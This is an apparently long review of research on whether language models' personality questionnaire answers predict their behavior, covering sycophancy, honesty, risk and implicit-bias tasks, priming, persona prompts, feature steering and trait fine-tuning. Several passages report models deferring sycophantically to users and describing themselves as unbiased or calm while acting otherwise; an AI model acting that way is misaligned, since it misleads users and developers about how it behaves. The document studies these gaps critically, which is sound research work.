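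An appendix gives other sources for the same expectation, but most concern job applicants who try to impress an interviewer, or questionnaires that detect people who describe themselves too favorably. Flattering an interviewer to get a job is quite different from changing one's mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees.

Some of the sources for implicit bias, including a meta-analysis, are directly about personality and prejudice. Others are about stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because they fear confirming a stereotype about their own group. That research concerns the targets of stereotypes, while the task measures whether the model stereotypes others. The sources for risk-taking include studies of adolescents and of construction site safety. Neither is much like a card game, and people are not very consistent across risk-taking tasks. The expectation that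 extraverts are overconfident has better support, from a study of overconfidence and the Big Five.

Some of the 28 signs may therefore be wrong, which would make a humanlike model look less humanlike than it is. But under the earlier assumption of a true correlation of .10, nearly half of the signs would have to be wrong to lower the expected share from 91 to 52 percent. The poor sourcing matters more for individual results. If a model's agreeableness score doesn't predict its sycophancy, for example, that result doesn't conflict with any well-established human pattern.

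### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also tested whether a persona prompt, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate," would change behavior. They phrased the instruction three ways, each with three sets of adjectives, and compared the results with runs without a persona prompt.

They measured the effect by how well a run's scores predicted whether the model had been given the persona. Agreeableness scores predicted this very well. In the result they highlight, the regression coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the run had the persona by about 52 (e^3.95). For sycophancy the coefficient was .03, so the same increase raised the odds by only 3 percent, which could easily be chance.

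Across the three phrasings, the coefficient ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from -.05 to .32 for sycophancy. The highest sycophancy coefficient was statistically significant and corresponds to a 38 percent increase in the odds. The persona may therefore have had some effect on sycophancy, but a far smaller and less reliable one than on the questionnaire.

A second persona, for self-regulation, gave a similar result. It raised self-reported self-regulation, and conscientiousness even more, but had no significant effect on how many cards the models turned. It also lowered self-reported agreeableness and openness, although these changes were not requested.

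A prompt containing the words "agreeable" and "cooperative" nearly determines the questionnaire answers, so the large effect there is not surprising. The small effect on sycophancy is more informative, but the experiment compared an agreeable character with an ordinary assistant, which training had already made agreeable. A persona can change this behavior when the characters differ enough, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

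### Asking about the act itself

A more basic objection to the 2025 study is that a broad trait predicts any single act poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a June 2026 paper from the same research group, addresses this objection by comparing the Big Five with questions about the specific behavior in each task.

They based these questions on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, the best predictor of an act is the intention to do it. The intention in turn depends on three things:

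- attitude, or whether the person thinks the act is a good idea;
- subjective norm, or whether they feel that others expect it of them;
- perceived behavioral control, or whether they feel able to do it.

Each question in the new questionnaire specifies a target, an action, a context and a time, whereas Big Five items cover general tendencies, such as whether someone is talkative. One of the new items reads "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and names the Columbia Card Task and the next 20 rounds. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about .47 on average.

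The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They kept the earlier tasks but treated honesty as one task, which left four. For each task they wrote two versions of the questionnaire, each naming a different policy. The card game had a loss-averse and a gain-seeking version, and the sycophancy task had versions about independent judgment and about deferring to the user when uncertain. They scored the model's behavior by how well it matched the policy in the questionnaire. With 27 combinations of settings and two policies, each model had about 54 runs per task.

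In the same-session design, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, with its answers still visible. In the separate-session design, it did the task in a new conversation with the same settings but without its earlier answers. The 2025 study had used only separate conversations.

| Task | Planned-behavior measure | Same session | Separate sessions | Better of two Big Five traits, same session |
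|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | -.07 | .06 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | -.59 | -.66 | -.03 |

In the same session, the planned-behavior measures had an average correlation of .40 with behavior on the first three tasks, close to the human figure. Correlations for the Big Five never exceeded .07. Models differed greatly, with an average correlation across all four tasks of .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and -.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

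### How the wording creates a correlation

The comparison favors the Theory of Planned Behavior by design, as the researchers acknowledge. Its questions name a policy and the behavior score measures agreement with that policy, while the Big Five questionnaire doesn't mention the policy at all. The researchers consider this difference the point of the experiment because they wanted to test specific questions, but it also affects what the correlations mean.

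Suppose a model always rates its intention 6 out of 7 when the questions are about independent judgment and 4 when they are about deferring, and its behavior fits the first policy perfectly but the second only half the time. Across the 54 runs, the correlation between intention and fit would be 1. But the version of the questionnaire the model received would predict its behavior just as well as its answers.

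The actual data look much like this. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the runs form two separate clusters, one for each version. Among runs with the same version, higher intentions go with a better fit only in the card game.

The researchers also compared pairs of runs that differed only in the version of the questionnaire. In the card game, shifts in intention correlated with shifts in the number of cards (.46). In the sycophancy task, the corresponding shifts were unrelated (-.02). Although the card game has the lowest of the three positive correlations in the table, it provides the best evidence that a model's answers predict its behavior.

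### Priming within a session

Reading and answering a questionnaire can itself change what a model does next, an effect known as priming. The average results for two of the tasks show how large this effect can be.

| What came before the task in the conversation | Switched to the user's answer | Cards turned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about independent judgment (sycophancy) or avoiding losses (cards) | 0% | 8.1 |
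| Questions about deferring (sycophancy) or seeking gains (cards) | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |

The questionnaires included no instruction to behave consistently with the answers. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither moral dilemmas nor card games, cut switching by more than two-thirds. So a developer who gives a model a personality test and then tests it for sycophancy in the same conversation will probably underestimate how sycophantic it is in normal use.

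Priming explains why the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to -.07 in separate sessions. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar from one session to the other (.59), but their behavior was not (-.02). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost reversed their behavior without the questionnaire.

The correlation for honesty fell less, from .67 to .53, but a few models account for most of what remained. In separate sessions it was between .86 and .97 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and no higher than .15 for seven of the others. With all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across sessions.

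Even these high correlations don't necessarily mean that one run's answers predict that run's behavior. A model with a single fixed habit will fit one of the two policies better than the other. If it also endorses that policy more strongly, the correlation will be high in separate sessions too. Such a correlation would still be useful because it would show that the model describes its usual habit correctly, but it would establish only that one fact about the model rather than 54 successful predictions.

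A fixed habit could also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. The researchers compare this pattern to people who try so hard to suppress a bias that they make it stronger. A simpler explanation is that the models endorse unbiased sorting when asked but assign words stereotypically regardless. Their sorting hardly changed with the questionnaire version or the session. In the matched pairs, stronger intentions to avoid bias did not go with more bias, as the correlation was slightly positive (.16).

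Whichever explanation for the negative correlation is right, a model's statement that it will treat groups equally gives developers poor evidence that it does.

### Did the Big Five get a fair test?

The researchers chose two Big Five traits for each task, which gives 88 correlations across the 11 models. Three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Whether that is surprisingly few depends on how many the experiment should have found if the traits were related to behavior as they are in people.

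Take a true correlation of .20, the figure the researchers use as a rough upper limit for people, and 54 runs for each correlation. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution, whose expected value in standard errors is

artanh(r) × √(n − 3) = .203 × √51 = 1.45.

A result is significant when this quantity exceeds 1.96. With an expected value of 1.45, that happens about 30 percent of the time, so about 27 of the 88 correlations should have been significant, compared with four or five by chance alone.

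The figure of 54 runs is too high, however, because it counts both versions of the planned-behavior questionnaire. The Big Five questionnaire had only one version, and each correlation seems to rest on about 25 to 34 runs. With 27 runs, the chance of a significant result falls to 17 percent and the expected number of significant results to about 15, still far more than the three observed. But if the true correlation were .10, the expected number would be only seven, and three would not be very surprising.

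Combining the results from all 11 models gives a more precise answer than counting significant results. For agreeableness and sycophancy, the combined correlation was .06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -.09 to .21. The intervals for the other seven pairs all end below .20, but five include .10. So the experiment makes a correlation of .20 unlikely for most pairs, but a correlation of .10, which is common in people when the behavior is a single act, remains possible.

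The runs hardly differ in personality, although this reasoning assumes that they differ the way people do. When the researchers repeated the Big Five questionnaire in another session under the same settings, the correlations between the two sets of scores were only .01 to .10, depending on the trait, far below those of the students who retook the BFI-2. Changing the temperature or adding "You are a helpful assistant" mostly adds noise around the same average rather than making a model more or less conscientious.

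Such noise makes a link with stable traits almost impossible to detect. If the retest correlation is .05, a true correlation of .20 shrinks to about .20 × √.05, or .04, even with a perfect measure of behavior. A study should then find barely more significant results than chance would produce.

The researchers argue that unreliable measurement is not the cause, because the Big Five scales reached human levels of Cronbach's alpha when the models played characters. But alpha only measures how consistent the answers to different items are on one occasion, and a model can answer consistently within each questionnaire and still get a different score the next time.

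The same-session result does count against the possibility that a model without stable traits is still strongly influenced by what it has just said about itself. If it were, answering "agree strongly" to a conscientiousness item would make it more careful a moment later, and the Big Five scores should have predicted behavior within the conversation, but they did not. Answering the questionnaire changed what the models did, but the particular answers made little difference.

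### More variation between runs and between models

To create larger differences, the researchers also had each model play 30 characters, such as a retired Saudi businessman, a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who enjoys video games. Some self-reports became much more stable, with the retest correlation rising from .01 to .61 for openness and from .02 to .33 for extraversion. The Big Five still did not predict behavior, and playing characters did not restore the link between intention and sycophancy across sessions (.09).

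For openness, this is better evidence against the questionnaire, because noise in the scores can no longer fully explain the result. It adds little for conscientiousness and neuroticism, because their retest correlations were still only .06 and .14. The researchers chose characters whose descriptions differed as much as possible, but the descriptions mostly concern jobs and interests, and a discus thrower might be tidy or untidy. Characters written to be high or low in conscientiousness would have made a stronger test.

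Comparing models with one another gave different results. This comparison is closer to a human study, where each data point is a different person, although it is debatable whether a model counts as an individual in that sense. Models with higher average neuroticism scores turned fewer cards, a strong link (standardized coefficient of .63, p = .003). Models with higher conscientiousness scores also tended to be more honest, but with only 11 models this could be chance. Models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

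With eight such comparisons and 11 models, one striking result could easily arise by chance. The models also come from eight companies and differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could affect both the neuroticism score and the choice of cards. To isolate the effect of neuroticism, a researcher would need versions of the same model that differ only in that trait.

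## Tests checked on human participants before use on models

Han and colleagues took their expected signs from published research, much of it on quite different tasks. A stricter approach is to test people on the task itself first. A researcher writes a scenario, has people respond to it and fill in a personality questionnaire, and gives the scenario to a model only if people's scores on the two agree.

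Checking a test on people is worth the extra work because test writers often misjudge what a response reveals. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took texts from two datasets that label each text with the personal value it expresses, such as tradition or achievement. They asked people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts and compared these ratings with a values questionnaire. Only 5 percent of the texts from one dataset and 10 percent from the other matched their labels.

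### Eleven scenarios for facets of the Big Five

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter approach to the facets of the BFI-2. It adapted scenarios from experiments in psychology and behavioral economics and kept them short so that little besides the facet would affect the choice.

In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, you are buying a cup for your office desk. A plain metal one costs 99 points and works perfectly. An optional upgrade adds a painting, a line of poetry or music that plays while you drink, but doesn't make the cup work better. You state the most you would pay for the upgrade, from 0 to 99 points, and then explain your decision in about 50 words. In every scenario, you are asked for a reason only after you give a number.

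GPT-5.4 scores the number and the reason together from 1 to 5, using a definition of the facet, some BFI-2 items and a description of each level. When four people scored 200 of the responses by the same rules, its score matched their median exactly for 64 percent and came within one point for 98.5 percent.

If the judge's scores for a scenario did not correlate significantly with people's questionnaire scores for the facet, the researchers rewrote the scenario and tested it on people again. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios. The number of participants varies by scenario because the researchers counted only people who saw the final version.

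| Facet | Participants | Correlation with the questionnaire (Spearman's rho) |
|---|---|---|
| Productiveness | 94 | .54 |
| Sociability | 94 | .53 |
| Organization | 47 | .41 |
| Aesthetic sensitivity | 94 | .41 |
| Intellectual curiosity | 94 | .36 |
| Assertiveness | 94 | .36 |
| Depression | 94 | .33 |
| Anxiety | 94 | .32 |
| Emotional volatility | 47 | .30 |
| Compassion | 94 | .28 |
| Trust | 94 | .21 |

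The other four facets (energy level, respectfulness, responsibility and creative imagination) have no scenario. When the researchers combined the scenarios into the five broad traits, the correlations ranged from .38 to .56.

### Putting choices and self-reports on one scale

A judge may rate answers more harshly or more leniently than people rate themselves. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues use quantile mapping, which replaces a judge's score with the questionnaire scores of people at the same rank. Suppose the judge gives a model's answer about the cup a 4. If 60 percent of the reference answers scored below 4 and 85 percent scored 4 or below, the model's new score is the average aesthetic sensitivity score of people between the 60th and 85th percentiles on the questionnaire.

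This treats a moderate correlation as perfect. With a correlation of .32, people at the 90th percentile for choices in the anxiety scenario would, on average, be at only about the 66th percentile on the questionnaire. People's mapped scores therefore normally differ somewhat from their self-reports, and a humanlike model's should too.

### What 14 models reported and what they chose

Each model took the BFI-2 and the scenarios in separate conversations, three times, at a temperature of 0. The knowledge-decision gap is the average squared difference between the two scores,

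G = average of (K − D)² over the five traits and three runs,

where K is the trait score from the questionnaire and D the score from the choices. The table shows two of the traits and the overall gap for people and five of the models.

| | Neuroticism, reported | Neuroticism, from choices | Conscientiousness, reported | Conscientiousness, from choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.82 | 2.89 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 0.445 |
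| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00 | 2.49 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.33 | 3.72 | 3.06 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.22 | 2.93 | 3.92 | 2.61 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5 | 1.08 | 3.39 | 4.97 | 3.76 | 1.789 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.36 | 2.95 | 4.45 | 2.92 | 2.170 |

Thirteen of the 14 models scored lower on neuroticism in their self-reports than in their choices, and all 14 scored higher on conscientiousness. Yang and colleagues suggest that models give socially desirable answers about neuroticism. GLM-5 fits this well, since its self-reports describe someone almost perfectly calm and organized, while its choices are much closer to those of an ordinary person.

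Openness is also desirable, but nine models reported less of it than their choices showed. One possible reason is that imaginary points are worth nothing to a model, so it may give them up easily for the painted cup. The two scores also cover slightly different things, because only the questionnaire score includes creative imagination.

### Why the human gap is a poor yardstick

Most of the human gap of 0.445 comes from scatter between individuals, although its size suggests that people are less consistent than GPT-4o. The gap is an average squared difference, which equals the square of the average difference plus the scatter of individual differences around that average. For people, the average differences on the five traits are 0.14, 0.09, 0.18, -0.08 and -0.07, and their squares average only 0.014. The remaining 0.431 is scatter, because some people report more extraversion, for example,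 than their choices show, and others report less.

A moderate correlation produces about this much scatter. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.64 points and correlate at .47, the middle of the range for the five traits, the expected scatter is 2 × 0.64² × (1 − .47), or about 0.43.

For GPT-4o, by contrast, the average differences account for 0.272 of the total of 0.283. Its scores vary little because they come from three runs of one system, not from 94 people. A higher temperature would probably not increase the variation much. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 25 models gave advice on 2,262 dilemmas, answering each one 20 times at a temperature of 1. Even on dilemmas that divided people almost equally between two actions, an average of more than 91 percent of a model's answers favored the same action.

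How a model compares with people therefore depends on whether it counts as a group or as one person. People as a group have almost no bias on this measure, while GPT-4o consistently understates its neuroticism and overstates its conscientiousness. But if GPT-4o counts as one person, it is more consistent than the average participant.

It would be more useful to know how many people have a larger gap than a given model. As a rough estimate, if the five differences were independent and normally distributed, about a third of people would have a larger gap than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about one in a thousand would have a larger gap than GLM-5.

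Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, has the smallest gap, and its BFI-2 scores are close to 3 on every trait. A person who answered 3 to every BFI-2 item would score exactly 3 on all five traits. If they then chose like the average participant in every scenario, their gap would be only 0.196, close to the model's 0.189. Two scores near the middle of a scale are close together even if they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues point out that a low gap in such a model is therefore not evidence of a consistent personality.

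### Persona prompts change choices too

Yang and colleagues also told the models to play characters who were high or low in each trait, with a target score of 4 for high and 2 for low. In 12 of the 14 models, self-reports came closer to the targets than choices did. Self-reports missed by an average of 0.44 points and choices by 0.59. For five of the 12 models, the two misses differed by less than 0.06 points, but for some others the difference was large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, missed by 0.12 points in its self-reports and 0.55 in its choices.

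However, the personas did affect choices. A model that ignored them and always scored 3 would miss both targets by one point, and any other constant score between the targets would give the same average miss. An average miss of 0.59 means choices for high and low characters differed by at least 0.8 points, compared with at least 1.1 for self-reports. Qwen3 1.7B missed by more than 0.9 on both measures, so it hardly responded to the personas.

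The targets are also easier to hit on the questionnaire. A model can score exactly 4 by choosing the second-highest answer on every item (or the second-lowest on reversed items). In a scenario, the judge uses only five levels, so quantile mapping produces only a handful of possible scores, possibly none of them close to 4 or 2.

### A reflection prompt

To reduce the gap, Yang and colleagues had models answer three questions before each choice: what their personality traits are, which of these the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. This cut the average gap across 13 models by 21 percent, from 1.130 to 0.892. Twelve of the models improved, and Qwen3 8B got worse.

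The experiment used only one run per condition, and its baseline gap was puzzlingly high. In the main experiment, the same 13 models had an average gap of 0.819 without reflection, lower than the 0.892 they reached here with it. The difference between the two baselines is larger than the effect of reflection in this experiment, so the 21 percent estimate is uncertain.

On seven models, the reflection prompt reduced the gap by 0.416, while only reminding the model of its persona reduced it by 0.330. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Most of the reflection prompt's benefit may therefore come from restating the personality just before the choice.

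The third question also includes an instruction to be consistent, so a smaller gap partly reflects the model following instructions. Without that instruction, keeping the questionnaire answers in the same conversation still reduced the average gap for seven models from 0.890 to 0.419. This resembles the priming effects in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. A developer could use reflection to keep a character consistent, but a smaller gap after reflection is not evidence that the model had a stable trait to begin with.

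### How much the human check establishes

The human correlations are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues kept the scenarios whose correlations were statistically significant. With 94 people, a correlation must exceed about .20 to be significant. A scenario with a true correlation of .20 would reach significance only about half the time, and when it did, its measured correlation would average about .28. The results for trust and emotional volatility were barely significant, so they are the most doubtful. Those for productiveness and sociability are much too strong to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the final scenarios on new participants, which would give a fairer estimate of all 11 correlations.

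They also acknowledge that a link found in people may not hold in models. People who would pay for a decorated cup tend to value art, but a model might make a high offer because it has learned to be enthusiastic about whatever a user suggests. The participants all answered in Chinese and came from a fairly uniform population, so their scores may not be a suitable comparison for a model tested in another language.

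*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) defines traits from differences between models instead of borrowing them from psychology. It compares the models' self-reports on a 100-item questionnaire with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 open-ended responses. The average correlation was .09, and self-reports and behavior agreed only on verbosity. The Big Five's human origin therefore can't be the only reason that models' self-reports don't match their behavior.

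More fundamentally, scenarios chosen because they agree with self-reports don't provide an independent measure of behavior. Some people may like to think of themselves as art lovers but never spend money on art. They would rate themselves highly on "Values art and beauty" and also offer 80 imaginary points for the painted cup. A scenario that recorded their actual purchases might correlate less with the questionnaire. The researchers would then rewrite or drop it, so the method can favor scenarios that share the questionnaire's errors.

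The scoring adds to the overlap because the judge reads people's explanations of their choices alongside items from the questionnaire. Someone who writes that beauty matters to them may score high partly for describing themselves. Reporting the correlation for the number alone would show how much the explanation contributes.

Yang and colleagues call the questionnaire a reference point, not a behavioral gold standard. Their results can show that a model's self-report and its hypothetical choices disagree more than a typical person's do. To find out whether the choices predict anything else, researchers would need to compare the scenarios with friends' ratings or recorded behavior.

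### Scenario tests with weaker human checks

Most scenario tests for models have had less human checking than this. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents TRAIT, a test with 8,000 items on eight traits, including the Big Five. GPT-4 expanded 71 questionnaire items into scenarios in which a user asks for advice. Each scenario has two answers typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. Two people trained in psychology guessed which level each answer represented in 200 of the items, and were right 97.5 percent of the time.

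The answers are easy to recognize, but nobody checked whether people high in a trait choose them. Advice also depends on the user's interests. In one extraversion item, the user could attend an exclusive show the night before a crucial deadline. GPT-4 recommended staying home to work, which counts as introverted but is also what a sociable friend might say. The answers are not very stable, since reversing the order of the options on the Big Five items changed the level chosen about a third of the time.

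TRAIT resembles a situational judgment test, which describes a realistic situation and asks the respondent to choose what to do. Psychologists have long used such tests on people, often to select employees. In one item for self-consciousness, two colleagues start laughing and whispering while you give a presentation. Checking your clothes or losing your train of thought scores 1, and carrying on or asking whether something was unclear scores 0.

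Language models can now write these tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 40 items for five facets and gave them to 443 people without discarding any. Correlations with a standard questionnaire ranged from .36 for compliance to .68 for self-consciousness. Item selection can't have inflated these figures, so generated scenarios can agree well with self-reports even without rounds of revision.

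The new test did less well on other outcomes. Li and colleagues measured self-discipline in 130 students with both the scenarios and the questionnaire. Scenario scores correlated -.28 with gaming addiction and -.04 with well-being, while questionnaire scores correlated -.47 and .37. Both outcomes were also self-reported, which may have favored the questionnaire. Even so, a scenario test that agrees with a questionnaire may not predict the same outcomes.

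In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a psychologist and a patrol officer rated 30 police scenarios for qualities such as realism. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people choose an action in each of their dilemmas, which shows what most people prefer but not how the choice relates to personality. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn questionnaire items into open questions such as "What would you do?" and compared the wording of these questions with that of validated tests.

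### Testing the items on new people

Value Portrait, the test most similar to ActTraitBench, uses 104 real questions that people asked chatbots or sent to advice columns, each with five possible replies. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and took a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers kept a link between a reply and a trait if the correlation was significant and stronger than .30 in either direction. Of 2,600 possible links, 287 passed. With samples this small, about 110 would pass by chance, so more than a third of the links kept may be false.

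Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, carried out the check that ActTraitBench lacks. They divided the participants into five groups, identified the links in four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. People in the held-out group gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire scores (p = .001). The links therefore hold in new people as a set, though many individual links may not.

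They then measured how likely eight models were to produce each reply, and used this to rank the five traits for each model. These rankings correlated on average only .26 with those from a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and .11 with those from the ten-item one, while the two questionnaires correlated .77 with each other. With just five traits to rank, the result for a single model is very noisy, and correlations for individual models ranged from -.80 to .90. An average of .26 across eight models is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

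There is clearer evidence that the questionnaires agree with each other more than with the replies (p = .016). Song and colleagues attribute this difference partly to questionnaire items whose purpose is obvious. When they reworded the items to hide which trait each one measured, the models' answers became less consistent.

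## Does behavior move when a trait is prompted, steered or trained in?

Changing a trait and observing the model's behavior can rule out explanations that a correlation leaves open. If two copies of one model differ only in the trait, a difference in their behavior can't come from their size or maker. It could in the June 2026 study, which compared different models.

### The comparisons a training experiment needs

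Fine-tuning a model on a trait changes it in other ways too. The model is trained on thousands of new examples, usually in one format and style, and these can alter its choices regardless of which trait they express.

Comparing a trained model with the original shows only that something changed. Comparing it with a version trained toward the opposite trait helps to identify the cause. In a stock-trading task from a study described below, a small Llama model chose to sell in 37 percent of cases. It sold in 30 percent after training toward one personality and in 28 percent after training toward the opposite one. Both kinds of training had much the same effect, so a researcher with only one of these versions might wrongly conclude that its trait discourages selling.

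When the two versions do differ, comparing each with a version trained on the same amount of neutral text, the control already used in the filing task, shows how much each trait contributed. Suppose the original model gives away $40 of $100, the neutral version $49, an agreeable version $50 and a disagreeable version $44. Agreeableness then added only $1, and disagreeableness took away $5. Comparing the agreeable version with the original model would wrongly attribute the full $10 increase to agreeableness.

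These comparisons identify the cause of a change in behavior. To find out whether the change resembles the trait in people, researchers also need a human result for the same behavior.

### Prompted models in games

Persona prompts are the easiest way to change a trait. Han and colleagues found that they changed questionnaire scores far more than they changed sycophancy, but they did change models' choices in ActTraitBench.

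Zakazov and colleagues compared prompted models with people in the ultimatum game and the obedience experiment. Each prompt described one trait with a list of adjectives at one of nine strengths, such as "a bit" or "extremely". In the ultimatum game, models from four companies played the responder 50 times for each combination of trait strength and offer. Models prompted to be more agreeable accepted more offers, as more agreeable people do. Every model accepted fewer offers when prompted to be more open, although the 2007 human study found the opposite.

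In the obedience experiment, three models continued a story whose opening lines described the personality of a character called the Teacher. The table gives the average shock level at which the Teacher stopped.

| Model | Least agreeable | No personality given | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

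Agreeable Teachers stopped earlier, but agreeable people in the French game show gave stronger shocks. That human result is so uncertain that the mismatch is weak evidence against the models. The stories about agreeable Teachers often included remorse and apologies to the learner. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the character was.

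For conscientiousness, neither extreme differed significantly from the model without a personality. But Llama's two extremes differed from each other in the human direction. Its conscientious Teachers stopped at level 25.3 on average and its unconscientious ones at 19.1. With 50 runs each, that difference is significant on its own (t = 2.2). In the other two models, the extremes differed by less than one level, so Llama's difference could still be chance.

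Persona prompts therefore changed what these models chose, but only one of the four directions found in humans clearly appeared. The obedience result also partly reflects how the model writes characters, because it narrated what a character would do rather than making a decision itself. The result also varied between versions of GPT-4o, with the August 2024 version reacting much more strongly to the agreeable prompt than the May version.

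Yeh and colleagues used two opposed persona prompts at once in the dictator game. The model scores each possible next word under the high-trait prompt (A) and the low-trait prompt (B), and the method combines the scores as

A + λ(A − B).

Setting λ to 0 gives the high prompt alone, and −1 gives the low prompt alone. The researchers varied λ from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, so six of the seven settings exaggerate the contrast far beyond what either prompt would produce.

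The amount shared correlated .49 with λ for agreeableness, .74 for honesty-humility and -.03 for emotionality. Honesty-humility also predicts sharing better than agreeableness does in people. The emotionality result is a useful control because it shows that exaggerating a trait does not always make the model more generous.

But the .49 is for agreeableness in the six-trait HEXACO model, so it isn't direct evidence about the Big Five trait. It also shouldn't be compared with the human .16, because it measures how closely sharing follows a trait level that the researchers set to extremes, while the human figure comes from people who mostly score near the middle. Some of the prompts also come close to telling the model what to do. One sentence for high honesty-humility was "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain."

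### Steering one internal feature

Steering changes a model's internal activity directly instead of giving it a description of a personality to follow. *From Representations to Behaviors* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with each pair showing how a high scorer and a low scorer would typically react to the same situation. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they reworded every reaction, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature does not depend on particular words.

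Strengthening or weakening the chosen features moved the model's advice in both directions on TRAIT, the scenario test described earlier. It also raised some scores and lowered others on SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities, in patterns the researchers consider consistent with research on people.

The change in advice is more relevant than a higher score on an ability test, which may reflect greater skill at the task rather than different preferences. However, TRAIT's answers lack a human check. The researchers also used a lenient standard for choosing features, requiring only that steering a feature clearly change the response to at least one of their open-ended questions.

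### BIG5-CHAT: training on dialogues

BIG5-CHAT (Wenkai Li and colleagues, ACL 2025) is a set of 100,000 dialogues for training Big Five traits into models. The researchers trained models on Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known, then used those models to push another model's word choices toward the high or low end of a trait as it wrote the dialogues.

They trained Llama models on the results in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favor one reply in a pair over the other. Yeh and colleagues point out that the work covers only the extremes of each trait.

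Training worked better than prompting on two Big Five questionnaires, and it produced correlations between traits that were closer to those in people. This supports the claim that the models' self-descriptions change. Their writing should change too, because the training examples are dialogues in a certain style.

The closest thing to a behavioral check was a set of reasoning tests, on which models did better if training had made them more conscientious or agreeable, or less extraverted or neurotic. The researchers compare this pattern with findings on how the same traits relate to cognitive performance in people.

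Reasoning tests have right answers, so they measure ability and leave little room for preference. Conscientious people may do well at school because they put in more effort, but a model may do badly on a test because it has learned to imitate the mistakes of careless writers. A researcher could tell carelessness from lost ability by giving the low-conscientiousness model the same problems with an instruction to check every step. If its score recovered, the training had changed its habits, and if not, the training had probably damaged its reasoning.

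### SPACE: training toward Thinking or Feeling

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, measured choices much more directly. They used a set of tests called SPACE to compare versions of four small models trained toward the Thinking or the Feeling type of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. That questionnaire sorts people into one of two types on each of four scales. Thinking types are supposed to decide by logic and consistency, and Feeling types by personal values and concern for others. In people, Feeling overlaps with agreeableness but is not the same trait.

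The training data were 12,159 pairs of replies, with a Thinking reply and a Feeling reply to the same instruction. DPO increases the margin

m = log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log[p(other) / p₀(other)],

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and p₀ the probability that the original model gives to it. Swapping which reply counts as preferred produces the opposite version. The Thinking and Feeling versions therefore learned from exactly the same texts, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of opposite traits. There was no version trained on neutral text.

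The table shows percentages for the Thinking version, the original model and the Feeling version, in that order.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling answers on a questionnaire | 39 / 63 / 83 | 39 / 43 / 59 | 30 / 39 / 54 | 41 / 48 / 57 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 3 / 24 / 72 | 11 / 28 / 68 | 88 / 89 / 93 | 64 / 64 / 67 |
| Asks for more information about a recommended film | 6 / 21 / 75 | 20 / 36 / 84 | 82 / 87 / 92 | 65 / 65 / 68 |
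| Chooses the riskier lottery | 51 / 54 / 70 | 47 / 49 / 70 | 68 / 71 / 75 | 76 / 75 / 75 |
| Chooses the gambling machine it knows less about | 84 / 74 / 31 | 38 / 21 / 3 | 58 / 49 / 40 | 37 / 34 / 31 |

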